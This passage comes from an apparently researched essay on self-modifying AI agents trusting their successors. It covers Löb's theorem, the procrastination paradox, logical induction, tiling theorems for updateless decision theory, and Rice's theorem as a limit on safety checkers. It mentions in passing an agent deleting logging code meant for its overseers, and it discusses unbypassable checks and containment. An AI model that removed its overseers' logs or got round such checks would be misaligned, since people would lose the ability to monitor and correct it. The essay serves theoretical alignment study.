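Now suppose that the agent wants to build a successor of the same design, which also uses *T*. It would like to repeat the argument that its designers used. Write Safe(*a*) for "action *a* is at least as good as the fallback", and □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*". By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove in *T* that

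if the successor takes a suggested action *a*, then □Safe(*a*).

To approve the successor, it needs to prove that

if the successor takes a suggested action *a*, then Safe(*a*).

The missing step is □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), or "if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe". The agent needs this for every action, because it does not know in advance which one the successor will choose.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this step useless. It applies to any system that has mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic to describe them. By the theorem, if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* proves *φ*. So *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only for statements *φ* that it proves anyway.

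The proof needs three facts about □. If *T* proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it. *T* proves that □(*φ* → *ψ*) implies □*φ* → □*ψ*. And *T* proves that □*φ* implies □□*φ*. The proof also uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent, according to *T*, to □*L* → *φ*. This sentence amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*", and a standard construction due to Gödel produces it. Assume that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. Then *T* also proves each of these lines:

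1. □*L* → □(□*L* → *φ*), because *L* implies □*L* → *φ*.
2. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*φ*), by the second fact.
3. □*L* → □□*L*, by the third fact.
4. □*L* → □*φ*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □*L* → *φ*, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. *L*, because line 5 is equivalent to it.
7. □*L*, by the first fact, because *T* has proved *L*.
8. *φ*, from lines 5 and 7.

If *φ* is Safe(*a*), a system that supplied the missing step for every action would therefore prove every action safe, including one that destroys the world. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the system would prove that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy, since every other policy would be at least as good. If *T* does not supply the missing step, the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

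Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If *φ* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*φ* → *φ* says that *T* never proves a contradiction. A consistent *T* cannot prove this about itself, because it would then prove 0 = 1.

The difficulty arises only when the agent has to approve proofs that it has not seen. If the successor shows it a proof that a particular action is safe, the agent can check the proof and reach the same conclusion in *T*, without assuming anything about *T*'s reliability. The agent could therefore avoid the difficulty by checking each proof as it arrives, but then it would not have handed control to the successor.

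### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The Vingean principle requires that an agent be able to trust a successor through its general properties, without predicting its exact actions. This excludes another apparent solution, which is to simulate the successor and check exactly what it will do. If an agent could already compute every choice its successor would make, the successor would be no better at choosing. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot work out what characters far more intelligent than the author would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on this kind of reasoning, which they call Vingean reflection. They treat it as one part of ensuring a good outcome for people if AI systems improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.

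Proving general properties of a program can be enough to trust it, even without predicting what it will do. Someone who plays chess badly can write a program that plays well, and can prove from its code that it will make only legal moves, without being able to predict those moves. Similarly, an agent can prove that its successor's motors will respond only to commands that come with a valid safety proof. But this again establishes only □Safe(*a*), from which the agent still cannot derive Safe(*a*).

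Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the same difficulty. They describe its fallback as remaining a Gödel machine, so every target theorem must show that the rewrite is strictly better than doing that. But the machine cannot prove that its own system is consistent, and a verifier that uses an inconsistent system could accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that the rewrite is better than staying as it is.

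Schmidhuber's lever is an exception. Pressing it now earns a reward that the agent can never recover if it waits, whatever policy it adopts later, so the proof does not depend on how well its later self would reason. The same is true of the trip to the shops. A rewrite that speeds up the proof searcher is much harder to justify, because its value depends on what the machine later proves.

### What the ways round cost

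The simplest remedy is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added axioms that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. These systems are all consistent if ZFC plus one further axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. Set theorists commonly assume this axiom when they prove ZFC consistent. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the missing step, that whatever *T*₆ proves is true.

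The agent can do this only seven times before its descendants reach *T*₀. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the last. For example, *T*₇ proves that *T*₆ is consistent, which *T*₆ cannot do. Starting at a higher level allows more steps, but the number is still finite, even if logicians extend the sequence past all the finite levels. In this model, an agent that does nothing counts as rewriting itself into an identical agent, so it may use up a level even when it changes nothing.

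Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite chain of systems in which each *T*ₙ has the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true. The plain version is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns any proof in *T*₀ into a proof in *T*₁. *T*₀ can prove this, so it can also prove that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about itself can prove every statement, including false ones.

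Their repair attaches a condition to the axiom in *T*ₙ, which now applies only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every number. The starting system is ordinary arithmetic, which can verify the condition for each number separately but cannot prove it for all numbers at once. *T*₀ therefore cannot shift all the indices, and the chain is consistent. However, *T*₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held. From this it proves that the condition fails for some number, and therefore that ZFC contains a contradiction, which is false if ZFC is consistent.

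Fallenstein later constructed an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each system proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems which say that some computable check succeeds for every number. If a computer could in principle calculate how the environment develops, "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*, for any *t*" has this form. "The AI will cure malaria at some time" does not, because no finite amount of checking could refute it.

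Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent that discounts the future can put a comparison of expected utility into the permitted form. With a discount factor of 0.9 and scores between 0 and 1 at each step, everything after the first 50 steps contributes at most about 0.05 to a possible total of 10. The agent can therefore replace a claim about the infinite future with a series of claims about the first *n* steps, each with a small allowance for the rest. The agent can then justify an indefinite sequence of rewrites, which makes this the most promising of these methods.

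Another method from 2013, parametric polymorphism, uses a single system for every generation. It adds to *T* a symbol *k* that stands for some whole number, without specifying which. Under the new axioms, if *k* is above zero, anything the system proves about *k* is true of *k* − 1. The resulting system is consistent whatever the value of *k*. If *k* is 0, the axioms hold automatically because they only apply when *k* is above zero. If they hold when *k* is 5, then everything the system proves is true when *k* is 5, which is what the axioms require when *k* is 6. The same argument leads from each number to the next.

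The agent then asks for proofs that its plans are safe for *k* steps. If its successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the agent can conclude only that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps, but this is enough because building the successor takes one step. An observer outside the system can make *k* as large as they like, and so conclude that the whole chain is safe for any number of steps. But the agent cannot prove that *k* is above zero, and it is unclear what *k* would mean to an agent that based its decisions on it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say their methods show that the obstacle can be avoided, but that the underlying puzzles are only partly solved.

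### The procrastination paradox

These devices are awkward, so a designer might prefer to let each agent trust the next. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of how this goes wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. Because it trusts the later self's reasoning to be sound, it concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, and it waits. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

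One can turn this story into a formal proof using self-trusting axioms, which is unsurprising because such axioms prove everything. The informal argument is more worrying because it does not mention formal systems and needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. Versions of it undermined two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button because it cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing, and pressing is its fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent on the descending chain that started with *T*₇ and moved down a level each time it waited could wait seven times before the version with *T*₀ had to press. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to permit safe rewrites without also permitting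 endless delay. A deadline would help, because the last version before it has no later version to rely on, but many goals have no natural deadline.

### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa is a working program that repeatedly replaces the part of itself that decides what counts as a proof. It is a theorem prover, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs. Its core is a small proof checker that accepts only elementary steps, which makes proofs enormously long. Milawa therefore lets the user install a new checker that accepts larger steps, once the current checker has verified a proof that every theorem the new one accepts could also be proved in the original's small steps. The second checker then helps to verify a third, and so on. The last checker is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs by itself. The proofs that lead up to it contain about 13,000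 theorems.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, present evidence that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it. In a shorter version of the work, Myreen and Davis describe how they used another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core, 2,000 lines of Lisp code, follows that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about the software that runs Lisp programs on an ordinary processor. The final theorem is that when Milawa runs on this software, it prints only true theorems.

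Löb's theorem doesn't get in the way, because Milawa never has to prove that its own logic is truthful. According to Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, a sound program is one that accepts only theorems. To install a new checker, Milawa needs to prove that

if the new checker accepts *φ*, then □*φ*,

where □ refers to the original logic. This is a fact about how a program handles proofs, like the statement that an agent can prove about its successor by reading its code. The step from □*φ* to *φ* happens only in HOL4, outside Milawa. That is a single step down a chain of systems, with a person at the top who has decided to believe HOL4. "Accepts only theorems of the original logic" is thus an exact invariant, and the logic itself never changes.

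An agent could follow the same plan by taking an action only if *T* proves that the action's direct effects are safe, and installing a successor only if *T* also proves that the successor follows this rule. The second kind of proof is about how the successor handles proofs, so the agent can approve a copy of itself without the missing step. An outside observer who believes *T* is truthful can then show by induction that no descendant ever takes an unsafe action.

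Under this plan, none of the agent's descendants can replace *T* with a stronger system, and all of them inherit any error in *T*. The agent can prove that its successors will follow the rule, but not that their actions will be safe. It therefore cannot derive the rule from its goal and has to value the rule for its own sake. The rule also does not ensure that anything useful happens, since an agent that only installs copies of itself obeys it.

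### Does the obstacle matter?

Bukatin believes that MIRI's excessive focus on the Löbian obstacle derailed most of its work on self-modifying systems and kept it from stronger positive results. He argues that no formal proof can be completely reliable in practice, because the axioms may describe reality badly, the proof checker may have bugs, and the people in charge may make mistakes. He cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which ended in disaster after such mistakes had made the software's verification worthless. The Löbian obstacle is one more source of doubt, and the sensible response is to reduce the overall risk by combining proofs with tests, checks on the running system and redundancy.

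When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, he said the aim was to keep each self-modification from adding a significant independent chance of catastrophe, not to reach absolute certainty. Statistical tests always leave some such chance, whereas proofs from the same axioms all share a single risk, that the axioms are false. He expected something like proof to suit certain changes in the early stages, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals, because a computer chip behaves far more predictably than the outside world.

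The obstacle prevents even an agent with consistent and true axioms from approving a safe successor, however good its proofs are. This weakens Bukatin's objection, which treats the obstacle as part of the danger that the logic might be inconsistent. His point about the axioms is stronger. Each new version may run on new hardware or act in new situations, and someone has to describe these afresh. Each description adds a separate risk of error, and a proof that starts from a wrong description does nothing to reduce that risk. Tests could catch some of these errors, although Bukatin concedes that testing a system more intelligent than any before it may reveal a problem too late.

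Another objection comes from program verification. Software engineers routinely prove useful facts about complicated programs, and Löb's theorem does not stop them because they examine what each particular program does. A self-modifying system could likewise choose successors that are easy to verify, as long as the verifier understands their design. The reply is that nobody can examine the millionth version this way before building the first, since later versions will use design principles that no one has yet discovered. The only argument available in advance is that each version will reason correctly about the next, which is the kind of argument that Löb's theorem blocks. But a developer who intends to inspect each version before switching it on may never need such an argument, because each proof has to cover only the next version.

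In the discussion under Yudkowsky's announcement, one commenter doubted that any formal model chosen so early would resemble the AI systems eventually built. He wrote that a self-improving AI might as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and he preferred to wait until the likely design became clear. Yudkowsky answered that a simple model lets people say exactly what it fails to cover. He compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which is far from building a strong chess computer but shows that one understands the problem. He also acknowledged that the method does not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility under uncertainty, because new evidence can lower a probability, whereas a valid proof stays valid when the agent learns more. The commenter's doubts seem fairly well founded so far, since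 current AI agents do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. But an agent that reasons informally about its successors could still fall into the procrastination paradox.

Others would avoid the problem by keeping a top level that the system cannot alter. Another commenter in the same discussion imagined an AI with an unchangeable thinking algorithm, an unchangeable decision algorithm that contains its main goal, and a database of beliefs that it can revise. Such a system could not wreck its own reasoning even if it came to believe that it should. But he thought the restrictions might prevent the system from becoming very intelligent, and that the meaning of the goal could change as the system revised its beliefs.

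The fixed part must also restrict what the rest can do. A universal computer's rules of operation are fixed, but they let it run any program, so they guarantee nothing about its behavior. Milawa's unchanging logic does provide a guarantee, because Milawa accepts only formulas that can be proved in it. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a check that every action has to pass and that no later version can edit or bypass. If developers can build one, the agent never has to prove that its own proof system is reliable, and we have to trust the people who designed the check instead.

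## Do agents that reason with probabilities escape the proof problem?

An AI system that acts in the real world can rarely prove that an action is safe, so it usually has to settle for judging that the action is probably safe. This removes the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) built on his observation and showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility has no motive to modify itself. But such an agent still needs a reason to trust its later judgement, and the theorems so far have assumed most of that trust.

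### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Löb's theorem does not carry over to an agent that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If it did, then whenever the agent could prove "if I give *φ* a probability of at least 90%, *φ* is true", it could also prove *φ*. Let *φ* be the statement 0 = 1. The agent can disprove *φ*, so it knows that its probability for *φ* is close to zero. It can therefore prove that the condition "I give *φ* at least 90%" is false, and a false condition implies anything. This means the agent can prove the if-then statement, but it cannot prove that 0 = 1.

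This argument does not work for proofs, because a consistent agent cannot prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

Löb's own proof breaks down at its third line, □*L* → □□*L*. An agent can know its own probabilities only to within a small margin. If it gives *L* at least 90%, it can be practically certain that its probability for *L* is above 89.9%, or above 89.99%, but not that it is at least 90%. Any margin, however small, stops the proof, because the proof needs the same threshold at every step.

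If two agents each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, then both cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that such results do not carry over directly to agents that use probabilities.

Removing an obstacle also does not show that an agent can trust itself. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed in 2013 that a system of probabilities can describe itself consistently to within a small margin, but they had no way to compute one. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky cautioned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone found a computable version and worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

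### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

Standard probability theory cannot describe an agent that is unsure what a program will do. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows logically from the definition of π, so the rules of probability require the agent to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, what a successor will do in a given situation follows logically from its code and the situation.

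*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) represents doubt about logical statements by treating probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal language is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Prices change daily while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run one for any theorem prover, although extremely slowly.

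The inductor's beliefs are good because any pattern its prices missed would be a source of profit. If a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, the inductor learns to believe them, often long before the theorem prover reaches them. If its axioms are consistent, it also learns to expect that no contradiction will turn up within any given computable length of time. It never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent, so it does not violate Gödel's theorem.

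The inductor's probability for a sentence today is approximately the probability that it expects to have later. This is not yet trust. An agent could give *φ* 50% and be sure that its later self will give *φ* 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected later probability would still be 50%. The self-trust theorem excludes this. Roughly, for any probability *p*,

P_now(*φ* | P_later(*φ*) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

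where the bar means "given that" and ≳ allows for an error that vanishes over time. If the inductor learns that it will later consider *φ* more than 95% likely, it now considers *φ* at least about 95% likely, even if *φ* seemed improbable before. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the step from □Safe(*a*) to Safe(*a*) that a proof-based agent cannot take.

The precise theorem lets the inductor learn its later probabilities only to within a small margin, because the result can fail if it learns them exactly. Let *χ* be the sentence "my later probability for *χ* will be below 50%". If the inductor learned that this probability would be exactly 50%, *χ* would be false, and the inductor would give it a probability close to 0. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 50%, but not on which side, it gives *χ* about 50%.

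All of this concerns beliefs. A logical inductor has no utility function and chooses no actions, and the later self it trusts is the same algorithm after more computation, not a rewritten one. Accurate beliefs also don't guarantee that an agent keeps its goals, since a book lover who became an arsonist could still predict correctly which books would burn.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of the work, someone could set all of an inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. The guarantees therefore don't rule out a serious error on a day when the agent can do something irreversible.

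Sam Eisenstat extended self-trust to actions. His agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each action, and it eventually expects no gain from handing its next *k* choices to another algorithm. This holds only if *k* is fixed, the other algorithm is efficient and doesn't use the inductor's prices, and the agent is good at judging the results of actions it did not take. The set-up also excludes environments that predict what the agent will do, which cause trouble for the usual theories of rational choice.

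### Trust between the moments of an agent

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties. A property rarely tiles by itself, because the argument that an agent will keep it usually depends on other properties, which must then tile as well.

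This definition concerns only the agent's motives, so an agent whose properties tile may still lose them by accident or through outside interference. It may also discard them if it is indifferent to keeping them, because the theorems exclude only a strict preference for self-modification. For example, an agent that neither gains nor loses by keeping a log for its overseers might delete the logging code.

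The same definition covers people. When a person can justifiably trust an AI system in this sense, the system is aligned with what that person wants. If the system trusts the person in this sense, it does not want to interfere when that person tries to correct it or shut it down.

Whether an agent trusts its later self depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it turns beliefs and goals into choices. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a being named Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows either of the standard theories, causal or evidential decision theory, would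 refuse. Before the toss, such an agent may therefore want to rewrite its later self so that it pays.

An agent can also fail to make a change it needs. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a blackmailer reads an agent's original source code to predict whether it will give in. An agent that uses causal decision theory sees no point in resolving to refuse, because it regards the original version's choices as independent of its own. It can still be blackmailed even though it could rewrite itself.

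Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is a family of theories intended to avoid such conflicts. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. It gives Omega the $10 even after seeing heads, so its earlier self has no reason to change how it will choose.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, chooses only the action for the present observation, picking the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's original beliefs. UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses the whole policy at once.

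The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it this is the second round and asks again. The agent knows the rules throughout. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise.

UDT 1.0 has to guess what it will do in the other round. If it assigns probability *q* to pressing red there, green is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars and red is worth 5*q*, so it presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green both times. A UDT 1.0 agent with *q* above two-thirds would rewrite its other self to press green, so it does not trust that self.

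### The short theorem for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues pair every self-modifying action with an imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to. Every policy then has an effective version, in which the robot only pretends to rewire itself and later chooses to do what the rewiring would have forced it to do.

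The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Some such assumption is needed, because an environment could otherwise give agents lower utility just for leaving themselves unchanged.

Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective version that includes none and, by fairness, is worth exactly as much. This proves that no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy without self-modification. In counterfactual mugging, for example, rewriting oneself to pay is worth $45, and so is a policy of paying without any rewriting.

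Fairness is a weaker assumption than the modification-independence that Everitt and colleagues assumed, because it allows the environment to respond to what the agent would do. In the earlier example, Alice cooperated once she saw that the agent had changed its utility function to penalize breaking promises. A UDT agent would keep its promise without changing its goal, and if Alice could foresee this, the agent would gain the same 7 units. Fairness still excludes an Alice who insists on seeing the penalty in the utility function, whatever the agent would do without it.

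Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one calculation, so there is no later decision-maker to trust. The result therefore doesn't address the Vingean principle of trust without prediction. The calculation is also infeasible in practice, because with only 100 possible observations and two actions for each, the agent would have to compare 2^100 policies, or about 10^30.

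### Two theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices to later calculations, so it offers a real test of trust. The button example shows that its choices can undermine one another unless a further condition prevents this. Demski and colleagues first assume policy coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent as the corresponding action in its own policy. The pessimistic agent violates this condition because pressing green twice is the best policy overall, but each green press looks worse to the agent than pressing red.

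Suppose a coordinated agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Coordination then implies that the ordinary action in that version looks just as good to the agent, which contradicts the strict preference. The proof is valid, but the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes the agent thinks well of its own decisions. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

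Their next theorem relies instead on how the agent reasons about its decision procedure. Suppose that it must choose *A* or *B* now and *x* or *y* later, and that it values the combinations like this:

| | Later *x* | Later *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *A* now | 6 | 8 |
| *B* now | 5 | 7 |

Suppose it can also do *A* in a way that forces its later self to choose *y*. The argument that it gains nothing by this has four steps, each with its own assumption:

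1. Forcing *y* is worth 8, the same as doing *A* normally when the later self is going to choose *y* anyway (fine-grained fairness).
2. The agent expects at least 8 if it does *A* and its later self supplies the second half of the best combination, whatever that turns out to be (faith in joint argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value).
3. The agent is certain that the second half of the best combination is also the later action with the highest expected utility when considered alone (action coordination).
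4. The agent is certain that its later self will choose that action, because it knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 (knowledge of the decision procedure).

Doing *A* normally is therefore already worth at least 8. A fifth assumption, limited self-modification, restricts each modification to forcing one ordinary action in response to one other observation. The theorem satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent only has to know how its later self will decide, not that it will choose *y*.

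### How much the assumptions already contain

The second step assumes most of the agent's trust in its later self. Suppose the agent thinks its later self has a 25% chance of choosing *x* by mistake. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5, while forcing *y* is worth 8, so the agent modifies itself. Faith in joint argmax excludes such doubts. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

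The assumption allows overconfidence. An agent that expected 9 from its later self would satisfy the assumption and leave that self unchanged, however poorly that self was going to choose. The theorem can therefore show that an agent will keep its decision procedure even if the procedure is a poor one.

The proof also treats the agent as logically omniscient, meaning it has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. It has a single coherent set of probabilities and can calculate expectations about its own expectations exactly. But what UDT 1.0 will choose is a consequence of the agent's code and beliefs, so an omniscient agent would already know that its later self would choose *y* and would not need to trust it. The theorem requires an agent that knows how much its later action will be worth but not what the action will be, and it is hard to see how an agent with limited computing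 power could be in that position.

Logical induction is the natural replacement for logical omniscience, but it fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. The agent would need to use what it works out later without giving up the benefits of commitment.

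Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking as UDT 1.1 treats evidence in a variant of counterfactual mugging. In this variant, Omega uses a biased coin and first shows the agent some trial tosses. If Omega's gift depends on what the agent would have done after these same tosses, UDT 1.1 estimates the bias from them and pays unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the gift instead depends on how likely the agent was to pay across all the trial tosses it might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays regardless of what the tosses showed. UDT 1.1 therefore takes account of evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to make an agent treat the results of its own thinking this way.

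One difficulty is that thinking changes the agent's whole list of probabilities rather than producing separate observations, and a sentence that describes the whole list is longer than any sentence on it. In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed a way of assigning probabilities to these longer sentences, so that each day's change in beliefs counts as learning from an observation. Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete and only conjecture that further conditions of this sort would yield a more realistic theorem.

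The self-modifications in the theorem are also very unlike changes to a neural network. Each one changes the response to a single observation, and it always works. Retraining a network adjusts weights that it uses for a vast range of inputs, so one update can alter many responses, and nobody can list the changes beforehand. The update may also affect how the network learns later. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the restriction considerably, though not completely. An agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, because they continue forever.

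### Uncertain actions and imperfect knowledge

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the position of an AI agent on a real computer, where installing software might alter the agent as a side effect. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) traces the paper to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that UDT's separate decisions could communicate with each other. In the button example, a message between rounds might achieve the coordination that otherwise requires a rewrite. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he started over several times, using the language model Claude 4 to help with the details. He considers the result an incremental improvement.

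Abram Demski has kept to the case of an agent that trusts itself, because it is the simplest case. His eventual aim, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, is to establish when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He thinks success would lead to practical advice for engineers who work on language models.

A later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows what its later choice will be worth. It first lets the agent underestimate this value by up to *ε*. The agent then prefers self-modification by at most *ε*, because the later steps of the proof do not enlarge the error. In the example with the table, the agent underestimated its later self by 0.5 and gained exactly 0.5 by forcing *y*.

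In the draft's next model, the agent faces the same decision over many rounds. It follows a design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, testing hypotheses that each pair a recommended action with a predicted reward. As it learns, its shortfall from the best possible value, its errors about which option is best, and its preference for modifying itself all tend to zero on average. The agent no longer needs to be omniscient, because it gradually learns enough from experience.

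An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making serious errors. Suppose it badly misjudged its later self in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would do so only 1,000 times in the first million rounds, and its average error would tend to zero, but the misjudgements would continue forever. If each one carried even a small fixed chance of a permanent, harmful change, those chances would add up to infinity, so such a change would eventually be practically certain.

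The draft also needs conditions to justify action coordination. It starts by assuming that one present action is best whatever the agent does later, and that the agent's present choice carries no information about its later one. An example in the draft shows why the second condition matters. One action is worth 0.9 if the later choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Another is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so the first is better by 0.1 either way. But if the agent expects to make the bad choice after the first action and the good choice after the second, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the worse action.

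One way to avoid the independence condition is to require only that the action the agent actually takes is the best one, no matter what the agent does later. The agent can check this for itself, but the guarantee then covers only situations that pass the check, and the best outcome may lie outside those situations.

Alternatively, the agent can commit itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It then needs no special pattern in the values of the combinations, and it doesn't have to modify itself to explore. Because of fairness, it can learn a modification's value by imitating the modification and then freely making the choice that the modification would have forced.

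This commitment does not help an agent that acts only once. It also requires every combination to have the same average reward throughout, so it does not cover cases where a mistake permanently reduces what the agent can achieve. The commitment must itself survive self-modification, and the draft does not show that the agent would keep it when faced with the incentive to stop exploring that Everitt and colleagues described.

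The draft still covers only modifications that force a single choice. It also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of probabilities, which lets the agent compare its own plans with its successor's on a common scale. A newly built AI system would form its own probabilities, so the proof would have to show how one agent can value decisions that another makes based on different beliefs, a problem the draft leaves open.

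## Can any algorithm tell whether the next change will break a property?

The agents in the last section had to judge their own successors. Developers could instead use a separate checker, a program that reads the system's code and its next modification and reports whether a given property will survive. But no checker can always finish and give the right answer for every system. This limit doesn't come from Löb's theorem, which restricts what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. It applies to any algorithm, even one that never has to prove itself reliable.

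### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program stops, running it will show that, but a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost everything people want to know about what programs do. It concerns properties of behavior, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input. "Never outputs a password" is a property of behavior, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because a long program and a short one can behave identically. If some programs have a property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

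The proof shows that an algorithm that recognised the property could also solve the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property, and that some program *G* has it. For any program *T*, we can write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, behaves like *G*. The new program has the property exactly when *T* stops, so the algorithm could determine whether *T* stops by checking the new program. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

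Safety is a property of this kind if it can be defined in terms of behavior. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces the core of their argument to Rice's theorem.

### The same limit, one modification ahead

Knowing that the present version of a system is safe does not make it easier to check whether a self-modification will keep it safe. An adding program from the LessWrong post *design implement and verify* shows this. The program contains another program, *T*. To add *a* and *b*, it first runs *T* for *a* steps. If *T* has stopped by then, it returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. If *T* stops after 1,000 steps, the program correctly adds 5 and 7 but gives 2,006 for 2,000 plus 7.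 It adds every pair of numbers correctly if and only if *T* never stops.

Now suppose a system returns *a* + *b* and will next replace itself with the strange program. It is easy to prove that the current version adds correctly, but its replacement will do so exactly if *T* never stops. Since anyone can build such a system for any *T*, a checker that was right about every system would solve the halting problem.

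The construction also works if we replace the correct sum with a safe action and the wrong sum with a harmful one. It works even though the checker can read every line of both versions.

If the successor gets any input wrong, the checker can still eventually find a failure by trying every input in turn. But when the property does survive, the checker cannot always confirm it.

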